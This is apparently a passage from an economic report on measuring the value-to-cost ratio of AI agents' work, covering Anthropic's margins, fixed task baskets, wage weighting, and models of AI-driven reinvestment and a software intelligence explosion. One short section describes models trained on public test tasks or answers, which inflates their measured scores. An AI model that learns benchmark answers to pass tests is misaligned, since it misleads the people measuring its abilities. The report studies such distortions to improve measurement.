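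Expensive short-term contracts explain much of the third-quarter decline. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under these contracts and, Rijo reports, paid significantly more for it than under its long-term contracts. The filing doesn't give the difference, but if short-term computing cost about 50% more, paying the long-term rate instead would have returned the ratio to 2.08. Another $2.0 billion of expenses came from matching employees' donations, which is unrelated to the cost of running models.

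Price cuts had a smaller effect. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, or roughly 3% of what it would otherwise have been.

*Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic counts the full price of Claude sold through cloud platforms as revenue, including the part the platforms keep. This makes the margins look better than they are. If the platforms kept a tenth of total revenue, the third-quarter figure would fall from 1.72 to 1.55.

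### Where prices are below cost

Anthropic's average margin does not rule out selling some work at a loss. About a fifth of its revenue comes from subscriptions, which charge a fixed monthly fee for a usage allowance. Willison, a software developer and blogger, describes a project run on a subscription that used Claude tokens worth an estimated $25,000 at list prices. The most expensive individual plan costs $200 a month. Few subscribers use nearly that much, but for those who do, the ratio of value to cost is far too low if calculated from list prices and may depend on a subsidy if calculated from the fee. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* describes AI use as still partially subsidised and predicts that prices will change once Anthropic has public shareholders.

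Companies that build products on other developers' models can subsidise users too. The coding company Cursor had a gross margin of −23% in the quarter ending in January 2026, according to The Information. It spent $1.23 to serve customers for every dollar they paid, so work worth 10 times what a customer paid would have been worth about 8 times what Cursor spent. Some startups also record part of their inference spending as marketing, which makes their gross margins look higher.

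An introductory offer can distort a ratio in the same way. Willison lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens until the end of November 2026, and at double those prices from 1 December. An inference-only ratio would halve that day, even though neither the model nor the cost of running it had changed.

### How the ratios change at cost

For customers who pay by the token, list prices are probably higher than the cost of running the model. Anthropic's revenue reflects subscriptions and negotiated discounts, so its margin at full list price should be higher than its average margin. Assuming other developers have similar costs, the table applies the 58 and 29 cents per dollar to four earlier examples and shows the effect of doubling the list price.

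| Example | Ratio | Twice list price | List price | 58% of list | 29% of list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour software task, half of attempts acceptable | Inference-only | 8 | 17 | 29 | 57 |
| Same task, with checking | Full-cost | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Office task, 74% success rate | Inference-only | 13 | 27 | 46 | 92 |
| Same task, with expert review | Full-cost | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
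| Freelance projects, Opus 4.8 at its spending cap | Inference-only | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| OpenAI research team, from the staff survey | Inference-only | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 1.1 |

Valuing computing at the supplier's cost instead of its list price would hardly change the full-cost ratios for software and office work. It matters much more for freelance projects and research, where it could turn an apparent loss into a gain.

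The relevant cost depends on the decision. A developer that already has a trained model and spare chips should count only the cost of running the model. For the industry to break even, prices must also cover training, research and staff. Anthropic's total operating expenses were $1.03 per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, or about 92 cents without the donation charge. Its average price was therefore well above the likely cost of running its models but close to the full cost of the business.

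The cost of inference also depends on how heavily the chips are used. A provider can serve many requests in one batch, so each request costs less when demand is high (PitchBook, 2026). But in the third quarter, Anthropic needed more computing than it had secured in advance and had to buy expensive short-term capacity, so the extra requests probably cost more than average.

Anthropic could soon have more computing capacity than it can sell. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion of its spending commitments, almost all for computing and infrastructure, fall due in the 12 months after September. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, a year's sales would come to about $68 billion, slightly less than those payments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that these commitments would squeeze margins if demand slowed. Anthropic would have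 to pay for its chips even if they sat idle, so it would have a reason to cut prices as long as they stayed above the small extra cost of running the chips. Weak demand would then raise its customers' inference-only ratios even if agents had not improved.

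## How to build a series, and what distorts it

The ratios in earlier sections come from different tasks, prices and standards of quality, so combining them would not give a reliable trend. Tracking the ratio over time requires repeating the same calculation on the same tasks, much as statisticians measure inflation by pricing a fixed basket of goods every month.

### A fixed basket of tasks

The procedure has five steps:

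1. Choose a basket of tasks for each category of work, such as software, office work or design. For each task, record what a person would charge and what standard a buyer would accept.
2. Run each new model on every task several times. Record the tokens it uses, how often it succeeds and how long people spend checking its work.
3. Price the tokens at that date's list prices, because subscriptions and introductory offers may be subsidised.
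4. Calculate the full-cost ratio for each task, which includes failed attempts and checking.
5. Report the share of tasks in each category with a ratio above 1.

Each round should include both the newest model and the cheapest one that meets the standard, since their costs can move in opposite directions.

If the measurer stores token counts separately from prices, a price change doesn't require a new run. Gundlach and colleagues added a data point whenever a price changed, which gave them 138 data points from 93 models on the science questions. They ignored price rises caused by cheap providers dropping an old model, since the technology had not become worse.

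The share of tasks with a ratio above 1 is more informative than the average ratio, which a single task can dominate. Suppose nine tasks have a ratio of 0.5 and a tenth has a ratio of 500. The average is about 50, but the agent is worth using on only one task in ten.

The share of tasks with a ratio above 1 doesn't change when a task's ratio rises from 2 to 20, so the median ratio is worth publishing alongside it. The share is also imprecise when the basket is small. If 40 of 100 tasks are above 1, the 95% confidence interval for the share in the whole category is roughly 30% to 50%. Comparisons between rounds are more precise because the tasks stay the same.

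Eventually agents will do nearly everything in the basket, and the measurer will have to add harder tasks. The measurer should then run the old and new baskets together for one round. If 80% of the old tasks and 50% of the new ones are above 1 in that round, the 30-point drop comes from the change of basket, not from a change in the agents.

### Weighting the categories

Combining the categories into one figure requires deciding how much each one counts. Wage weighting counts each category in proportion to what employers pay people to do that kind of work. The calculation multiplies the number of workers in each occupation by their average pay, then divides the total among the occupation's tasks according to the time they take. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment and wage data, and the public database O*NET lists the tasks in each occupation.

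Anthropic uses O*NET in its Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for. The January 2026 edition estimated how much of each job Claude could do by weighting the job's tasks by their importance and by Claude's success rate on them. A value-to-cost series could use the same method, replacing the success rate with the share of tasks whose value-to-cost ratio is above 1.

Weighting by AI use gives very different results from weighting by employment or wages. In the June edition of Anthropic (2026), computer and mathematical occupations account for about 30% of surveyed Claude users and a similar share of usage, but only 4% of US employment. If these jobs pay 1.5 times the average wage, they account for 6% of all wages.

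Suppose 70% of software tasks and 30% of other office tasks are above 1, and agents can't do any physical work. The table shows the combined share under each set of weights, assuming non-software office work makes up 44% of wages.

| Category | Share of tasks above 1 | Usage weight | Wage weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 70% | 30% | 6% |
| Other office work | 30% | 70% | 44% |
| Physical work | 0% | 0% | 50% |
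| Combined share | | 42% | 17% |

The wage-weighted figure is the better estimate of how much paid work agents could do at a profit, while the usage-weighted figure describes the work people already give them.

Usage weights also depend on whether they count users, sessions or tokens. Managers make up 23% of the surveyed users, but management tasks account for only 4% of sessions, because managers mostly use Claude for other things. Weighting by tokens would be even worse. Tasks from better-paid occupations generally use more tokens, but work typical of pharmacists, who earn $68 an hour, uses about a twentieth as many tokens as work typical of statistical assistants, who earn $24.

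An average across tasks can change because the mix of tasks changes, even if the value of each task stays the same. Anthropic values the tasks people bring to Claude at the average hourly wage of the workers who normally do them. On Claude.ai, its consumer product, the average across tasks fell from $49.30 to $47.90 over a period that PPC Land gives as January 2025 to February 2026. In the March edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) attributes most of the fall to an increase in simple questions about things like sport and the weather, and to programmers moving their work to other Anthropic products. The fall did not mean that any task had lost value. To avoid such false trends, the measurer should keep each task type's weight in the average fixed for several rounds, and calculate the average with both the old and new weights in the round when they change.

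Wage weights also introduce bias, because they assign the same value to every hour of a job. A marketing manager earning $80 an hour also writes routine emails, which a much lower-paid assistant could write. Valuing those emails at $80 an hour overstates the ratio of value to computing cost for the easiest parts of well-paid jobs. Where people sell a task separately, its price is a better measure.

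### Estimating when a task will cross 1

A series can also help forecast when agents will become worth using on a task. At a ratio of 0.1, the agent costs ten times what the work is worth, so if inference is the only cost, it has to fall tenfold for the agent to break even. This takes log(10)/log(5), or about 1.4 years, if inference costs fall fivefold a year, and one year if they fall tenfold.

Costs fall at different rates for different tasks. Gundlach and colleagues found that they fell 1.7-fold a year for the lowest band of science scores and 31-fold a year for the highest. A tenfold fall would take 4.3 years at the first rate and about eight months at the second.

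The cost of checking can delay the crossing much longer. In the next table, each accepted result is worth $100 and now costs $1,000, so the ratio is 0.1 in every row. The rows differ only in how that cost is split between inference and checking.

| Inference per accepted result | Checking per accepted result | Wait at fivefold | Wait at tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0 | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
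| $950 | $50 | 1.8 years | 1.3 years |
| $910 | $90 | 2.8 years | 2.0 years |
| $500 | $500, falling 10% a year | 15 years | 15 years |
| $500 | $500, constant | never | never |

If checking a result costs as much as the result is worth, the ratio can't exceed 1 even when inference is free. In the last two rows, the wait is the same however fast inference gets cheaper.

A higher success rate helps much more, because it reduces the cost of both checking and inference for each accepted result. Suppose the $500 of checking comes from an agent that succeeds on one attempt in ten, and each attempt requires $50 of checking and $50 of inference. If a new model succeeds on six attempts in ten at the same cost per attempt, the cost of each accepted result falls from $1,000 to $167. If the price of inference then fell fivefold, which takes a year at the slower rate, the ratio would reach 1.

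A task that agents never complete has no crossing date, because its ratio of value to computing cost is zero at any price. For other tasks, a forecaster should give a range of dates based on several rates.

### Tasks chosen because they are easy to grade

Test designers prefer tasks they can grade quickly and consistently. The same qualities make work easier for agents and cheaper to check, so a basket of such tasks usually overstates the ratio for its category. The trend may also be too steep, because developers can more easily train models on tasks with clear right answers.

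The bias can also go the other way. Brand and Burnham point out that the Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose results people can judge by looking or listening. This over-represents the kinds of work that agents do badly, which partly explains the index's low scores.

The choice of freelancers affects the value side of the ratio. To supply a project for the index, a freelancer needed at least 2,000 hours of work and $23,000 in earnings on Upwork. If experienced freelancers charge more than most, their prices overstate what the same project would usually cost.

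A better method is to draw tasks at random from records of real work, such as a company's job tickets or timesheets, before anyone considers how to grade them. Some tasks will still be impossible to grade, and the report should include how many. Suppose 40% of the sampled tasks can't be graded, and 70% of the rest are above 1. The true share of tasks above 1 in the category is then between 42%, if none of the ungraded tasks are, and 82%, if all of them are.

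### Prices that fall when work becomes abundant

In many ratios, the value of an agent's work is what people charged for that work before agents could do it. This value is too high if the price falls once agents can produce the work in large quantities.

For example, FT中文网's *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that a large agency used to pay translators $5 per minute of video for subtitles, then cut the rate to $1.50 when it began giving them a machine translation to correct. A ratio that still valued the translator's work at $5 would be 3.3 times too high for that agency. The error is probably smaller for finished subtitles, because the $1.50 pays only for the correction and the agency also has to produce the first draft.

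A leak in October 2022 allowed researchers to measure such a fall more carefully. Hackers stole an image generator specialised in anime art, and copies spread quickly in China. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, compared orders for anime characters on a Chinese art platform with orders for wallpaper images, which the leaked model could not make. They estimate that the leak reduced the average price of anime art by 64% and increased the number of orders by 121% and revenue by 56%.

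Most of the extra orders were cheap ones from individuals, while the price of commercial orders stayed fairly stable, so part of the 64% reduction came from a change in what people ordered. Applying the full reduction to a commercial illustration would make its ratio too low. Tracking the price of a fixed specification, such as a full-colour character with commercial rights, avoids this error.

Value can also fall without a change in price. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied a stock-image platform that charges the same price for every image. After the platform began accepting AI images, new images per month rose by 78%, but sales rose by only 39%. If both figures cover the same images, average sales per image fell by about 22%. Multiplying an agent's output by the unchanged price would miss this drop.

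A series should track the number of sales as well as their price. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) found that the mass arrival of AI-written books reduced sales of books by people. A study of Google Translate described in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found that translators' earnings fell without significant price changes.

Prices may fall even before agents can do the work well. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026), a freelancer in Bangladesh recalls clients who offered less for a design because "I can do this with AI, too". Another says the informal minimum for a logo had fallen from $5 to between $1 and $3. But this second freelancer blamed new competitors first and AI second, and only three of the 30 people Hasan interviewed described pressure on prices. Tracking the price offered for the same category of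 task, as Hasan suggests, would provide much better evidence.

The best correction is to publish two series, one at the original prices and one at current prices. The first tracks how much cheaper it has become to produce the same work. The second is closer to what a buyer would save today. Buyers can gain even when the second series falls. Someone who pays $1 for a logo that used to cost $5 is better off, even if the logo's ratio of price to computing cost has fallen.

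Falling prices for the work also delay the crossing date. If the price halves every year while inference costs fall fivefold, the ratio of price to cost rises only 2.5-fold a year. A task with a ratio of 0.1 then takes 2.5 years to reach 1, compared with 1.4 years if the price stays the same.

### The average use and the last use

A fixed basket of tasks tracks their average ratio of value to cost. The marginal ratio, the value of the last use divided by its cost, stays close to 1 however high the average is, because a sensible buyer stops when another use would be worth less than it costs.

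Suppose a company's first *Q* uses of an agent are worth 200√*Q* dollars in total. One more use is then worth about 100/√*Q* dollars, and the company stops adding uses when this falls to the price. The table shows what happens when the price falls from $10 to $1 per use.

| Price per use | Uses | Total value | Total cost | Average ratio | Marginal ratio | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100 | $2,000 | $1,000 | 2 | 1 | $1,000 |
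| $1 | 10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 2 | 1 | $10,000 |

A series based on the company's accounts would show a ratio of 2 in both years, and so no progress, although the company's net gain rose tenfold. A fixed basket of the first 100 uses would show the ratio rising from 2 to 20. Both series are correct, but the one based on the accounts includes thousands of new uses worth less than $10 each.

The average depends on the assumption about how quickly new uses lose value. Data on actual use generally understate how much the agents have improved for older uses. The opposite mistake is to overstate the return on new spending by assuming it will match the average. At a price of $10, the company in the table gets $2 for every dollar it spends, but another dollar would bring in only about $1.

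Some evidence suggests that people match cost to value. In the March edition of the Economic Index, use of Opus, then Anthropic's most expensive class of models, rose with a task's hourly wage. For each extra $10, it rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and by 2.8 points among developers paying by the token.

Employees who don't pay for their own tokens have less reason to stop at a marginal ratio of 1. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, told the Associated Press that many users choose Opus for everything, including emails (ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026)). A company can estimate its marginal ratio by cutting some teams' token budgets by a tenth and measuring how much accepted work they lose.

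### Changes in scaffolds and spending limits

A new model often arrives with a better scaffold, more tools or a higher spending cap, so scores rise faster than they would from the model alone. The Remote Labor Index's scores rose partly for this reason. Brand and Burnham report that these changes had begun by the time its testers evaluated Claude Opus 4.5.

Testing at least one old model in the new setup separates the effect of the setup from that of the model. Suppose an old model passes 5% of tasks in the old setup and 8% in the new one, and a new model passes 16% in the new setup. The pass rate has risen 3.2-fold. The setup accounts for a factor of 1.6 and the model for a factor of 2.

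A better scaffold is still useful to a buyer, and the series should count it as progress in agents but not in models. But if a higher spending cap doubles both the success rate and the cost of each attempt, the inference-only ratio doesn't change. The measurer should run each model at the old and new caps so readers can see how much of the improvement came from spending more.

People's skills change too. Claude users who had been customers for at least six months had a higher rate of successful conversations, as judged by Claude itself, than newer users. The gap was about five percentage points, or about four after Anthropic accounted for differences in tasks, models and countries. It may mean that people learn to use the tool, or that those who got poor results gave up. If users do learn, a company's ratio can rise for months without a new model, so a fixed basket should use the same written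 instructions in every round.

### Models trained for the test

Training a model for a known test, or accidentally training it on the answers, raises the measured ratio of value to computing cost. It also makes the ratio rise faster over time, because newer models have had more chances to learn from an older test.

Tests differ in how exposed they are to this. All 480 tasks in APEX-Agents are public, compared with 220 of GDPval's 1,320 and 10 of the Remote Labor Index's 240. Some of the freelancers' original work for the index is also online, so the testers block agents from visiting pages where it appears. Brand and Burnham warn that other websites may hold copies.

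A measurer can estimate how much familiarity with the old tasks raises a model's score by adding new, unpublished tasks in every round. If older models do equally well on the old and new tasks, but the latest model passes 70% of the old ones and 55% of the new ones, familiarity probably accounts for about 15 points. The series should then use the results on the new tasks instead of those on the old ones.

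Changes to the internet also distort the series. They make GDPval's forecasting tasks easier, and when Brand and Burnham checked the public tasks, two already depended on web pages that no longer worked. Giving every agent the same saved copy of the web would prevent both problems.

An automated judge that overrates newer models, as the Remote Labor Index's did, adds a false improvement to the series. Human graders should regrade a random sample of the work in every round, including work from older models.

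### Targets for using AI

Rewards for using AI encouraged waste at Amazon as well as at Meta. Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and ranked staff by token use, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Some employees responded by giving an in-house agent unnecessary work. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, reports that Amazon had told staff the ranking would not affect their performance reviews, but several thought managers looked at it anyway. Roytburg calls this a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

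The highest-ranked employee at Meta used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which Fortune (2026) values at more than $1.4 million by pricing every token at $5 per million. If 90% were cached input at a tenth of that price, the cost would be about $270,000, still far more than an engineer's monthly pay. Some Meta employees had left agents running for hours to increase their totals.

Waste of this kind lowers a ratio based on company spending. Suppose a team gets $300,000 of work from $100,000 of useful tokens, then spends another $50,000 to climb a leaderboard. Its ratio falls from 3 to 2. If the company then abolishes the leaderboard, the ratio returns to 3, although the agents have not improved. Meta and Uber both cut back in 2026, and *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon scrapped its leaderboard and AT&T capped employees' AI use. A rise in company-wide ratios that year would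 therefore be weak evidence that agents had improved.

Usage targets can also bias estimates upward. Anyone who treats spending on AI as a sign of its value will count the wasted $50,000 as evidence that the tokens were worth their price. Executives' accounts are only slightly more reliable. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that the company's best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was 5 to 10 times more productive. If that were accurate, the extra work would be worth 4 to 9 times the cost of the tokens, but one exceptional engineer's results are weak evidence about the other 85,000 employees.

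A fixed basket of tasks avoids most of this distortion because nobody in the test is rewarded for using tokens. If the series has to use company data, the measurer should record when each company introduced or ended its token-use targets and leave out the periods around those dates.

### The costs of reorganising work

A ratio for a single task leaves out the cost of preparing a company to use agents, which includes connecting software, writing instructions and training staff. The ratio is therefore too high for a company that has not yet done this work. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often meant reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI.

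These costs matter less when a company spreads them over many tasks. Suppose it spends $200,000 to set up an agent for a job worth $100, and each accepted result costs $20 to produce and check. The company has to redo the setup after two years.

| Jobs per year | Setup cost per job | Ratio without setup | Ratio with setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | $10 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 | $1 | 5 | 4.8 |

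A company deciding whether to start using agents needs the ratio that includes setup costs. Once it has paid those costs, it can't recover them, so the ratio without setup is the right one for deciding whether to continue. Agents may spread quickly as more companies finish reorganising, even if neither ratio changes.

A ratio for one task can also leave out the ongoing cost of supervision. By August 2026, agents working interactively with Anthropic employees put in six hours for every hour the employees worked. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. At $60 an hour, that would cost about $1,200 per person each week. In response, staff have built tools for monitoring many agents at once. These tools lower the cost of checking each task,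 but the time spent building and maintaining them belongs in the ratio too.

Adding the cost of training a model to the ratio can count that cost twice. Developers recover at least part of it through the prices they charge for tokens, so a buyer who pays list prices already contributes to it. If the measurer instead values computing at the supplier's cost of running the model, the training cost is missing, and the series should show the ratio both with and without a share of it.

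### One set of data, two opposite trends

Even without mistakes, a measurer's reasonable choices can reverse the trend. The next table contains invented data for two kinds of job. Between the two years, translation becomes much cheaper to produce and its market price falls by 60%, similar to the falls for subtitles and anime art. The company also switches to an agent for financial models that costs more and succeeds more often.

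| Job | Year | Market price | Inference per attempt | Checking per attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1 | $100 | $2.00 | $20 | 80% |
| Translation | 2 | $40 | $0.40 | $20 | 90% |
| Financial model | 1 | $400 | $10.00 | $100 | 40% |
| Financial model | 2 | $400 | $20.00 | $100 | 50% |

One analyst wants to know how much work a dollar of computing can produce, so she counts only inference and values both years' work at year 1 prices to keep changes in the market from affecting the result. Another wants to know what a buyer gains today, so he also counts checking and uses current prices. Both give the two jobs equal weight. The table shows the average ratio in year 1 and year 2 for every combination of their choices.

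| | Year 1 prices in both years | Current prices |
|---|---|---|
| Inference only | 28 → 118 | 28 → 50 |
| Inference and checking | 2.5 → 3.0 | 2.5 → 1.7 |

The first analyst would report that the ratio had more than quadrupled, and the second that it had fallen by a third. The ratio falls only when the analyst both includes checking costs and uses current prices, because cheaper inference can no longer make up for the lower price of translation when most of the cost is checking. With checking costs but fixed prices, it rises slightly, and with current prices but no checking costs, it nearly doubles.

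Weights can also change the result. If financial models account for nine tenths of the wages, the second analyst's ratio stays at about 1.7 in both years. The share of jobs with a ratio above 1 is 100% in every case, so it would not show any of these changes in a basket this small. Readers can resolve such disagreements by recalculating the ratio with other choices, but only if the measurer publishes the prices, token costs, checking times and success rates behind it.

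## How a high ratio could speed up growth and AI progress

When agents' work is worth more than it costs, the surplus can pay for more agents or better ones. In the reinvestment loop, income from agents' work buys more computing, which runs more agents. In the research loop, agents make AI software more efficient, so the same chips do more work, including more research. A ratio above 1 helps both loops, but it isn't enough to make either accelerate.

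### Reinvesting the income

Suppose a dollar spent on computing earns *v* dollars within a year, and the owner spends all of those earnings on computing the following year. Spending on computing then grows at a rate of *v* − 1 a year. If *v* is 1.5, spending grows by 50% a year and doubles every 1.7 years.

This rate lasts only if the added agents' work is as valuable as that of existing agents. If buyers start with the most valuable uses, *v* falls as computing grows. The table compares a constant *v* with one that falls because each 1% increase in computing raises income by only 0.8%.

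| Year | Spending with constant *v* | Spending with falling *v* | Falling *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | 1.50 |
| 1 | $150 million | $150 million | 1.38 |
| 2 | $225 million | $208 million | 1.30 |
| 3 | $338 million | $269 million | 1.23 |
| 4 | $506 million | $331 million | 1.18 |
| 5 | $759 million | $391 million | 1.14 |

An owner who wanted the highest profit would stop before the third year. An extra dollar of computing earns 0.8 times *v*, which falls below one dollar once spending passes about $249 million. The average return is still 1.25 at that point, so the loop can stop even when the average return is high.

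The loop also depends on how much of the work's value the seller keeps. If a customer pays $1 for work worth $10, the seller has at most $1 to spend on computing, and other costs come out of that first. Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its computing spending in the third quarter of 2026, but it made an operating loss, so it had no operating profit to reinvest.

Its computing spending is nevertheless growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI developers pay for most of their spending with outside investment. The current expansion therefore depends largely on investors' expectations of future income, and it could slow if investors lost confidence, even if agents' work remained as valuable as before.

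### How fast computing can grow

Money becomes computing only as fast as suppliers can make chips, connect power and put up buildings. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, tracks several of these limits:

- **Chips.** The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Performance per dollar improves by 49% a year.
- **Building time.** A data center that draws a gigawatt takes about 2.1 years to build.
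- **Size of sites.** The largest known site has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. A planned Meta site should reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

Spending on chips is growing by roughly 70% a year (2.5 divided by 1.49). If suppliers paid for this growth from income alone, *v* would have to be about 1.7.

Capacity to run agents has grown faster than raw computing power. The index used for this comparison, which Epoch AI lists under *AI chips*, includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. If agent capacity keeps growing much faster than spending, the price of agents' work will fall unless demand for it grows as fast as capacity.

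The time it takes to build new sites slows the loop. If a site takes 2.1 years to build and the investment then earns for one year, each round takes 3.1 years, so getting back 1.5 times the investment per round gives growth of only 14% a year. A single company can avoid the wait by renting existing chips, but that leaves fewer chips for other users, so it doesn't speed up the loop for the world as a whole.

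OpenAI and Anthropic have grown partly in this way. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that they used 15–20% of the world's operating AI computing at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their computing every year while the world total tripled, their share would rise from 20% to about 80% within five years. After that, their computing could grow little faster than the world total.

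Sustaining fourfold annual growth would then require spending to rise about 2.7-fold a year if chips improve by 49% a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of current world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy.

Finance may become a limit much sooner. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by five large technology companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to cover the difference.

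Electricity and local politics matter too. AI already draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's consumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 US data center projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

Shortages reduce *v* by raising the price of computing. By May 2026, rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. If income per chip stayed the same, this rise would reduce *v* from 1.5 to about 1.15. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage would push everyday users towards smaller models, while buyers who need the best models would pay more.

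To fund the current expansion from income, suppliers would need about $1.70 left for each dollar of computing after paying all their other costs, and new capacity would have to earn as much as existing capacity. The work must also have a large market. Physics calculations worth 253 times their computing cost won't finance many data centers if few people buy them. Software, office work and customer service are better candidates, but their buyers need a full-cost ratio above 1, which often depends more on the cost of checking the work than on the cost of computing.

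### When better software pays for its own improvement

The research loop can raise output without more chips. Once AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. But as researchers use up the easy improvements, each new one takes more work.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson of the research organisation Forethought compare these two effects using *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because each doubling of effort yields more than enough efficiency to double effort again, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

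Economists usually write the underlying model as:

rate of improvement = *δ* · *R*^*λ* · *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *A* is software efficiency, *R* is research effort and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and a higher *β* means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. We define *r* as *λ*/*β*. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *R* is proportional to *A*, so the rate of improvement is proportional to *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*). Growth accelerates if that exponent is above 1, meaning *r* is above 1.

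A small difference in *r* has a large effect. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and researchers never duplicate work. The fifth doubling takes 12 months if *r* is 0.8, six months if it is 1, and less than four months if it is 1.2.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate with earlier ones. The earlier estimates include one from computer chess by Erdil and colleagues, one by Davidson and Houlden in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), and two by Ho and Whitfill in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

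| Source | Basis | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none | 1–4 |

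Most central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data on both research effort and its results are very imperfect. Chess and computer vision may also be poor guides to language models.

Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation. They also expect an initial jump, because AI would suddenly add a lot of research labour. Their median estimate is that software would improve eight times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a range of 2 to 32. A jump of that size would matter even if *r* were below 1 and progress then slowed.

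Tadepalli's estimate depends directly on how fast inference gets cheaper. Its main source is the 3.2-fold annual improvement that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to algorithms. Combining this with three estimates from model training lowers the figure to about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates, measured on a logarithmic scale, is 1.07. Using the inference figure alone would raise the ratio to 1.36.

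The rate of efficiency improvement contributes more than any other input to the uncertainty about whether progress would accelerate. Better data on inference costs would therefore help forecasters a great deal. They would need to remove the effects of cheaper chips and lower profit margins, because using the full 5- to 10-fold annual fall in inference cost would lead them to greatly overestimate *r*.

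### Tasks that AI can't do

The condition on *r* assumes that AI does all the research. Until then, the tasks that still need people can limit overall progress, however cheap the other tasks become. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do a share *α* of research tasks, unlimited computing multiplies research output by at most 1/(1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − *σ*)). Here *σ* measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another, with 0 meaning that it can't. Tadepalli's main calculation uses 0.61, a value from an economic model rather than a measurement of AI research. The table shows the limit for different shares of automated tasks.

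| Share AI can do | Limit if *σ* = 0 | Limit if *σ* = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 6-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 370-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 130,000-fold |

Progress can accelerate without full automation, but only if the human share of the work shrinks fast enough. Tadepalli estimates how fast it is shrinking from METR's time horizons and the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After removing the part of the horizon's growth that came from more training compute, Tadepalli finds that the human share is shrinking about 3.5 times as fast as it must for progress to accelerate.

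This estimate is probably too optimistic for research. METR's tasks have clear, checkable results, unlike choosing a good research question. The model also assumes that an agent can do every task up to a certain length, but real agents fail at some short tasks and complete some long ones.

When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of simulations. That figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose and leaves out the computing needed for experiments, so it is not a forecast. The model also counts AI with better research judgment than any person's only as a gain in efficiency, so the figure could be too high or too low.

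### Whether experiments hold agents back

Researchers test ideas by training models, so extra agents can't run more experiments without chips to run them on. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated how far research labour can replace computing. In their main model the two are strong substitutes, so more agents could keep progress going with the same chips. In another version, which accounts for the growing size of the experiments that leading models require, labour can hardly replace computing.

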